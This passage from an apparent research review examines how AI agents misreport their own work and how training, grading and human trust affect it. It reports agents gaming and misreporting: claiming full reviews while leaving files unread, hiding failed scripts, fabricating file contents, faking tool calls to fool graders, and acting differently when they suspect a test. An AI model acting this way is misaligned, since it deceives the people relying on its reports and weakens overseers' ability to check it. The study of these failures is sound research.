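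Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes, but the number of episodes per message fell, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Developers were also moving from agents built into code editors to command-line agents, where self-reporting problems make up a larger share of episodes (26.7% against 20.4%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately, the share still rose in each, but not by a statistically significant amount.

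Counts based on users' objections miss failures that users don't notice, and misreporting may be especially easy to miss. *Babysitting AI Agents* sorted 6,623 failures that people described on Reddit into 23 categories. Misrepresentation accounted for 17.3% of them, and false accounts of the agent's own actions for 10.3%. In one case, an agent told a user that 15 files were up to date, and the user only later discovered that one wasn't. These shares are a poor guide to how often failures happen, since they showed no correlation with how many of the study's 73 survey participants had experienced each kind of failure.

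Across the survey's 23 categories of failure, participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and they rated false accounts of an agent's actions as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and some were imagining a failure they had never experienced. Still, regular users of these agents expected to have trouble catching a false report, and someone reading only digests would see much less than they did.

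### Unfinished reviews presented as complete

Researchers don't have to depend on users if they set the task themselves and know what a complete job requires. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with a test called OverclaimBench, which asked agents to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files in each scenario fit within what each model can process at once, so no agent had to skip any. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each collection.

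They ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. One model refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs.

The researchers then used a language model to compare each agent's account of its review with the measured coverage.

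| Run | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The last two rows, which Smyth and colleagues class as misleading, together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The last row consists of overclaims, meaning statements inconsistent with the agent's own action log. More than half of all claims of full coverage in the experiment were false, even assuming that every agent that opened all the files said so.

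Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The agents that admitted gaps missed even more, but their readers had a reason to look further. A reader who was told that a review was complete would probably take the absence of findings as a sign that there were no defects.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the claim, because the groups contain different mixes of tasks. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find. Runs that opened every file still missed a third of the defects, perhaps partly because 17.8% of those runs covered less than half of the lines.

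These results come close to directly measuring the disclosure rate for one kind of failure, the unread file. Agents disclosed the gap in 19.6% of incomplete runs, almost exactly the 20% assumed for world A in the refund example. The rate ranged from 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna to 41% for Anthropic's Opus 5. Out of 100 reviews each, luna completed 22 and disclosed gaps in three of the other 78, while Opus 5 completed 39 and disclosed gaps in 25 of the other 61. A supervisor who counted only reported gaps would conclude that Opus 5 was about eight times worse, although it had completed more of the reviews.

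Models' reports also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only eight of its 100 runs, but did not mention the gap in coverage in 54. Software that searches for false statements would find little wrong with those 54 reports. A better check would compare the full list of files with the files the agent opened.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, with large collections and defects spread over several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. But the instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, so agents that didn't mention unread files left out something the user had requested.

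In a further experiment of 1,200 runs, the researchers tested subagents, which are agents that the main agent gives part of a job. They ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five scenarios, sometimes requiring subagents and sometimes forbidding them. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews in both families of models, but it didn't make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Explicit overclaims became less common overall, but half of the incomplete reviews with subagents still contained one.

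The main agent in this experiment combines what several other agents tell it into one account, which is much like writing a digest. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Developers' own figures and newer models

AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

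Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card of June 2026, quotes a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39% of all its runs. The results are compatible because the first test concerned summaries of coding work and the second concerned long reviews that agents were likely to cut short. A supervisor who took 4.6% as a general rate of dishonesty would greatly underestimate how often agents make false claims about such reviews.

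The same system card also covers everyday use within Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's account of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, a restricted-access version of the model. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A supervisor would have trouble spotting either in a digest, since a guess written as a fact looks the same as any other statement.

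Later models haven't improved on every measure of honesty. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false. This differs from misreporting its own work, but it matters if whoever sets up the agent tells it to keep its digests upbeat.

Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice, according to the model's card (cited in cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much, or in which direction, this changes behaviour. An agent writing a routine weekly digest may have less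 reason to suspect a test, so its reports could be less honest than the audit suggests.

Newer versions have replaced several of the models in these studies. OverclaimBench tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in October 2026 the top models on Epoch AI's capability index were Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further upgrade on 9 November, and Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2 alongside the latest OpenAI model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Developers recorded the SWE-chat sessions even earlier, between January and April 2026.

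The limited evidence on the replacements suggests that the problem persists. Epoch AI also gave its research task to GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both of which had probably seen the human-designed method in training. Owen and Bye report that Astra built its entry on a partial copy of that method without saying so. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although it contributed little to the score.

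### Why the figures can't be averaged

The headline numbers range from 9% to 80%, mainly because the studies count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Main result | How a misreport comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions | Reports mention 9.4% | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports | 37.2% contain an unfaithful claim | Researchers compare report and log |
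| Tang and colleagues | Episodes where a developer objects | 22.6% concern self-reporting | The developer notices |
| *Babysitting AI Agents* | Failures described on Reddit | 10.3% concern false accounts of actions | The user notices and posts about it |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete review runs | 80.4% are misleading | Researchers measure which files the agent read |

None of these figures is the probability that a given line in a digest is wrong. The 37.2% from Yang and colleagues comes closest to something a supervisor could use, because they sampled ordinary reports and checked them whether or not anyone had complained. But they describe it as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents. It could be too low even for that sample, since some claims left too little evidence to judge.

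The first three studies in the table also overlap because they all draw on SWE-chat. It supplied all of the sessions in the Kraishan study, the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, and 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. Yang and colleagues also found their 339 admitted claims by starting from the annotations of Tang and colleagues. If developers who publish their sessions use agents in unusual ways, all three studies share that bias. Claude models produced about 95% of the agent responses that Tang and colleagues annotated in SWE-chat, so the collection provides little evidence about other companies' agents. The evidence from OverclaimBench, Epoch AI and Reddit is separate and supports the same conclusion.

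Nearly all of this evidence concerns coding or technical reviews. An agent that handles refunds might misreport less, because most of its tasks are short and OverclaimBench produced misreporting reliably only on demanding tasks. But a coding agent can usually run a test before it reports success, and the refund agent has no equivalent, so its report of "refund handled correctly" may be based only on its own reading of the policy.

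### From many self-reports to one digest

An error reaches the manager only if the agent mentions it in a self-report and whatever compiles the digest keeps it. Suppose the refund agent makes 20 errors in a week and mentions eight of them. If the program that writes the digest keeps half of those, the manager reads four, and the disclosure rate is 40% × 50% = 20%. These studies give some idea of how many errors agents mention, at least for coding agents, but not of how many a digest keeps, because none of them followed a set of self-reports into a digest.

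Condensing reports could also make individual claims less accurate. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent had tested a software plugin only against a simulated version of the program it was meant for. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung the next time the user tried it. "Should" expressed a little doubt, but a program that shortens a week of such messages to one line each could easily drop the word and list the plugin as fixed.

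Later corrections also make a digest's counts hard to interpret. If the agent reports a refund as settled on Tuesday and reopens it on Thursday, the digest might count one success, two successes, or a success and an error. The manager can't tell which unless the digest links reports about the same case.

A program that merges the week's reports could also help. It might detect that two reports contradict each other, or that the agent has reported fixing the same problem three times. If it can read the action log, it could also list the cases the agent never opened, the kind of gap that agents in OverclaimBench usually left out. The subagent experiment suggests that an agent combining other agents' accounts doesn't reliably disclose such gaps on its own. But the main agent in that experiment was also responsible for the review, so a separate program that only compiles reports might do better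 or worse.

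## Why agents overstate their work, and training them to report honestly

Smyth and colleagues gave the agents in OverclaimBench neutral instructions, but the agents still presented most of their incomplete reviews as complete. The most likely source of this habit is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

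A grader that sees only the agent's report, or part of its log, can score only how the work looks. Training then rewards the agent for making the work look good. Often the best way to do that is to do the work well, but on a long or difficult task it may be easier to write a convincing report than to finish the job.

### When the grader sees only part of the record

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare attempts at a task and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Lang and colleagues assume that these people see only some of what the agent does and guess the rest, whereas earlier theory assumed that they saw all of it.

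In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a piece of software, and an evaluator reads a log of the output. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Some invented numbers show what training would favour. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 points, skipping is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user has to find the fault without an error message. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so it values that outcome at 0.25 × −6 = −1.5.

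| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 |
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 | 3 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 4.25 |

Training produces an agent that hides errors because hiding them looks better to the evaluator, even though showing them is the best policy. Training would favor showing errors only if the evaluator believed that a silent log meant a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time.

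Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though their definition doesn't require intent. They measure how much better each attempt looks than it is, counting zero if it looks no better, and average this over the agent's attempts. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimate is higher than the truly best policy's and it also looks better overall. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2.25 points and the apparent value from 3 to 4.25.

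A suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it but does worse work as a result. Suppose an installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the evaluator tends to assume that no output means the step was skipped. Training may then teach the agent to print a long log that nobody wants. Managers who distrust short summaries could likewise end up with very long ones. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

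They prove that, provided the same events always produce the same log, if training replaces an optimal policy that doesn't look best with a worse one that does, the new policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Their model leaves out agents that tell people directly how the work went. The problem is probably worse with these self-reports, because they give the agent more control over what the evaluator sees.

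### Evidence that training does this

The best-known early experiment is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the question-answering set-ups, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

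However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that major bugs in the experiment's code made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 percentages are poor evidence of how strong the effect is.

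Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the incentive more directly, again on small models. In one task, a model had to decide whether a Python function was correct. It could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. The answer "correct" was rewarded without being checked, so falsely calling a buggy function correct always earned the reward.

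Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's evidence of a bug is confirmed. An honest attempt earns p × r on average, so bluffing earns more whenever b is greater than p × r. If b is 1, r is 1.25 and p is 0.7, an honest attempt earns 0.875 on average, which is less than bluffing earns. Raising r to 1.6 increases that average to 1.12, so the honest attempt earns more.

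This comparison predicted the results well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed when p × r was greater than b, but it usually did below that threshold. Some runs just below it recovered because the model got better at the honest task before it stopped attempting it. When the researchers instead rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, getting better at the task didn't increase the reward, and all nine runs below the threshold collapsed.

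The models that learned to bluff on the logic puzzles could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, since a simple classifier could separate the puzzles using the models' internal activations. Judging a puzzle differs from reporting on one's own work, and the researchers chose the rewards to produce bluffing. But as with "correct" on a puzzle, a grader often has no easy way to check "task complete".

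The evidence on why commercial models overstate their work is mostly circumstantial. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes the false claims its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's diagnosis deserves some weight because the company can inspect its own training, which outsiders can't do.

Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion from heavy use of Anthropic's models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful, and mainly blames poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. Agents tended to skip the parts that were difficult and hard to check. One ran a script to set up new machines, saw it print errors, and reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt asked later, the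 agent readily acknowledged that the script had failed.

That last detail suggests the agent had the information and left it out, much like the models that bluffed on puzzles. But these are only Greenblatt's impressions, mostly of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, and he acknowledges it is often unclear whether a failure comes from bad incentives or a lack of ability.

### A rival explanation

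Graders may not have been fooled. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the work in training may always have taken little enough effort for the agent to do it before claiming it was done. If so, an agent that aims to finish the work and an agent that aims to say it is finished would have behaved the same way and earned the same scores. The difference would appear only later, when someone gives the agent a more laborious task, such as checking 240 mathematical proofs.

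OverclaimBench can't distinguish these explanations, but a developer could. The developer would retrain the model on the same tasks, using a grader that checks reports against the action log instead of one that only reads them. If fooled graders caused the overclaiming, the retrained model should overclaim less. If the model's reports always matched its work in training, both graders would give the same scores, and the retrained model should overclaim as much as before.

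An easier test is to search existing training records for attempts in which the agent claimed to have finished work it hadn't. If such attempts are common and scored better than honest ones, the grading was training the model to overclaim. If there are almost none, the grading can't have had that effect.

The retraining test would need several runs of each kind, because chance alone can change how often a model admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it on an arithmetic puzzle. The grader checked each answer exactly but ignored whether the model admitted getting it wrong. Over 20 repeats of the same training, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Compared with the starting model, the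 admission rate rose in ten runs and fell in the other ten.

Even differences in how the hardware rounded numbers could move the admission rate from 19% to 85%. The model had also learned to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, and the phrase's frequency similarly ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. So training can leave honesty about failure to chance because the reward doesn't cover it.

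Training also discouraged admissions somewhat, because the algorithm gives one score to a whole attempt. When an attempt fails, everything in it becomes less likely, including an honest admission at the end. In a pilot of three matched pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this penalty raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points, but the penalty didn't explain why runs differed so much. Runs varied less in smaller experiments with two other model families.

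### Rewarding admitted failure on impossible tasks

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. This avoids much of the grading problem, because the grader can tell that any claim of success is false without reading the log.

Developers can make such tasks automatically. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a method for building test tasks that would also suit training. The method runs several agents on a task, finds the tools that every successful attempt used, and removes them.

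However, too large a reward for admitting failure could make an agent give up on refunds it would have handled correctly. In the mathematics experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, a model could answer a problem or say "I don't know". When the penalty for wrong answers was high enough, the model mostly stopped answering, although about 70% of its answers had been correct before training. The training therefore has to include plenty of tasks that the agent can complete.

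*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) documents the failures this training targets. It tested agents on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing information. In one case, an agent that couldn't download a file made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success.

But the training doesn't seem to have made OpenAI's agents honest about unfinished work in general. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after introducing the training, left 219 reviews incomplete in OverclaimBench and disclosed this in only 14 of their reports. The other 205 reports, 93.6% of the total, were misleading. About half of the 219 explicitly claimed full coverage. The other nine models in the benchmark gave misleading reports for 75% of their incomplete reviews.

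This is good evidence that a supervisor can't rely on the remedy in long, tedious tasks, but it doesn't show that the training failed at its purpose, because every review in OverclaimBench was possible. Unlike a missing tool, an unread file produces no error for the agent to report, so the agent has to keep track of what it hasn't done. There is also no version of GPT-5.6 without the training to compare with, and such a version might have done even worse. Comparing GPT-5.6 with other companies' models can't settle whether the training helped, since their training differs in many other ways.

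### Confessions

Another approach keeps the ordinary report and adds a second one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get another for admitting it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in.

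In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, and the labels might have fooled a careless grader. The model wrote in its confession that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it followed instructions, so the share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in half the cases, it confessed to about 91% of violations, but if it did so in only a tenth, it confessed to 56%.

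Training for honesty can also go wrong if the grader makes mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent rewarded for true answers does best by saying what it believes, and that random grading mistakes needn't change this. But if the agent learns to predict the mistakes, exploiting them may earn more reward than honesty. OpenAI tested something close to this by deliberately using a weak grader for both a model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

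That is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained on relatively little data. Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The refund agent that misreads the rule on opened packaging wouldn't realise its mistake either, so it wouldn't confess. Confessions should help more with errors the agent has the information to report, like the failed script. The manager will see a confession only if the software requests it and the digest includes it.

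### Grading reports against the log

The most direct remedy is to let the grader see what the agent did. A grader with the full action log can mark down "I read every file" if the agent opened only half of them. Smyth and colleagues distinguish this access from giving the agent feedback on each step. A grader can read the whole log and still return a single score. For overclaiming, access to the log matters more than whether the grader scores each step separately.

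This would work best for claims about actions. The grader can't tell from a log whether a refund was correct, so it would still reward some claims it couldn't check, as in the bluffing experiment. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided this problem on logic puzzles by rewarding only answers with checkable proof, and models trained that way stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. Their method would be hard to apply to most office work, which doesn't come with such proofs.

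Agents may also learn to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues describe how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log is useful for grading only if the agent can't write to it. Discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that further training might make models better at evading monitoring rather than better behaved, and that a conventional evaluation before release can't rule this out.

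### Higher and steadier disclosure

For someone who reads digests, successful training would raise the disclosure rate and also make it more stable from one version of the agent to the next. Feng and colleagues tested a way to make it more stable by penalising the model during training for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This reduced the standard deviation of admission rates across the 20 runs from 19 percentage points to 9, while the average stayed about the same. The model also lost some accuracy on the puzzles.

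With a larger model, the penalty cut false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%, and silence about failures from 21% to 2%, without reducing accuracy. Rewarding admissions directly can also work, but only while the model still admits some failures, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

Suppose the refund manager's digests report errors in 2% of requests, and the agent's disclosure rate could be anywhere from 26% to 90%, the range Feng and colleagues observed. The true error rate could then be between 2.2% and 7.7%. If the penalty kept the disclosure rate between 45% and 81%, about two standard deviations either side of the average, the true error rate would be between 2.5% and 4.4%. The manager could estimate the error rate more precisely even though the agent disclosed no larger a share of its errors on average.

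These figures come from a small model solving puzzles, and no vendor publishes a disclosure rate for refunds.

Managers could undo the improvement, because a digest that discloses more errors looks worse. Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a vendor trains on ratings of digests, and managers give low ratings to those that list many errors, they will teach the agent to disclose fewer errors.

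## How people come to trust automation too much or too little

A manager who rates a digest poorly because it lists many errors is reacting to bad news about an agent they never see at work. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how people respond when automation succeeds or fails, mostly using simulated cockpits and control rooms. Nearly all participants watched the automation live, so some findings apply much better than others to a manager who reads only digests.

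### Why people miss failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

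After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its misses than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. The researchers called this complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied.

Complacency therefore seems to depend on other work competing for attention, and the refund manager has plenty of other work on a Monday morning. The benefit of variable reliability is less likely to carry over to summaries, because people watching live could notice when the routine started to miss more. A digest with one figure for the week would average good days with bad ones, so the manager could miss the change.

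*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested how well people monitor automation that is about as reliable as real systems. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while checking several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. People also did worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays took more thought to monitor.

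In these studies, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well as its reliability rose. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, the dissertation behind the paper, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation were worse monitors overall. Singh, Tiwari and Singh likewise found more complacency with constant, highly reliable automation in an experiment with 120 non-pilots.

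A more reliable agent can still let fewer errors through, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of them. If an agent makes 20 errors a week and its supervisor catches 15, five get through. If a better agent makes two and its supervisor catches neither, only two get through. But the second supervisor no longer learns about the agent's errors, and may not notice if a new model makes more.

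In all of these experiments, anyone who looked at the screen could see the failure. A manager reading a digest can't see a wrong refund that the digest leaves out, however alert they are. But their effort may decline in the same way as in the experiments. A manager who opens a few cases each week may open fewer once several in a row turn out to be fine.

Tiredness probably matters less, because a digest takes only minutes to read. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible, but that is mainly a problem for people who have to watch for hours. Even for them, the problem may be modest when the task is mostly mental. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* reports that people's attention lapsed more often over time, with only small effects on their responses.

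### Following an aid against better evidence

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

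The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| What the aid did | Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
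| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | Not applicable |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

For the silent events, the researchers counted any response at all as correct, because it showed that the person had noticed.

An automated aid improved performance overall, but people who had it noticed only 59% of the events it missed, while people without it noticed 97% of the same events. People with the aid also followed about two thirds of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the gauges or map in front of them showed the instructions were wrong.

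On average, these people estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So they trusted the aid too little but relied on it too much. This is possible because, as Lee and See put it, trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. An accurate estimate of the refund agent's error rate may therefore not be enough to make the manager check its work.

Still, people's beliefs about the aid were related to how often they followed it. People who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and people who felt that it let them offload responsibility tended to follow more (0.66). These correlations come from only 39 people and don't show whether the beliefs affected behavior or the other way round. For example, people may have decided that the aid was responsible after they had followed it.

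Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and neglect evidence against it. Complacency means checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and working in a team didn't prevent automation bias.

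The refund manager's nearest equivalent to a gauge is the action log, which they would have to open separately from the digest, so they are even less likely than Skitka's students were to see evidence that contradicts what they are told. But some digests contradict themselves, for example with a line reporting that all refunds went smoothly above a table listing nine complaints. Skitka's result suggests that many readers would act on that line despite the table.

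### When not checking is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, researchers who study how people supervise machines, argued that missing a failure doesn't prove a person was complacent. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than an ideal monitor would have. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they warned against blaming the operator, since "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

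In Skitka's experiment, gauges returned to normal after ten seconds in the red, so somebody who looked at them every 20 seconds would miss half of the times they went red. That could still be the best schedule if looking more often meant losing the target.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests the objection. The model scores the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The most efficient strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which is consistent with complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

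This weakens the case from the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures people caught but not how often they looked. Bailey and Scerbo's results have the same problem. People clearly missed many failures in both studies, but some of those misses may have come from dividing their attention sensibly among too many tasks.

The events that students missed in Skitka's study are harder to excuse as a choice to focus on another task. If the students with the aid had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the target, they should have tracked it better than the students without the aid. They showed no significant advantage, and the two groups reported equal effort. Focusing on another task is also a weaker excuse for following the aid's wrong instructions, because the aid had just told people where to look. Some of them may still have judged that checking wasn't worth the time because the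 aid was usually right.

The objection applies to the refund manager too. The digests in worlds A and B both list four errors in 200 refunds. Suppose opening a refund costs $2 of the manager's time, and a wrong refund costs the shop $40. In world A, 16 of the 196 apparently correct refunds are wrong, so opening one saves about $3.27 on average, more than the $2 it costs. In world B, all 196 are right, so opening one saves nothing.

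A manager who opens none of them is complacent in world A but could defend the decision in world B. The manager can't tell from the digests which world it is, so some checking is worthwhile in either.

### How trust falls and recovers

People can also come to trust automation too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look at slides of terrain and decide whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

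The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. Digests that give a reason for every error risk the same effect. "Refunded twice because the customer submitted two forms" makes the problem seem to lie with the customer's forms, and may restore the manager's confidence whether or not the agent would make the same mistake next week.

The first-failure effect is a sharp drop in trust after an automated system first fails, followed by a slow recovery. Later work shows a similar drop with driving automation. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) summarises an experiment by Mishler and Chen with 122 participants. Their trust fell significantly when the system malfunctioned, and it also fell when the system asked the driver to take over. A takeover request discloses that the system has reached its limit.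 Managers may similarly lose trust in an agent because its digests disclose its limits.

With enough experience, people's trust follows reliability to some extent. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, describe work by Yu and colleagues in which people used an automated system to find faulty items on a simulated production line. Nobody told them how accurate the system was, but they got feedback as they worked. Their trust settled at a level that correlated with the system's accuracy, although failures affected trust more than successes did.

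People also differ in how readily they trust machines, and these differences persist even after they have used one. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 trials with an automated aid. Their trust afterwards depended on both the aid's reliability and their general tendency to trust automation. Two managers who read the same digests could therefore form quite different opinions of the agent.

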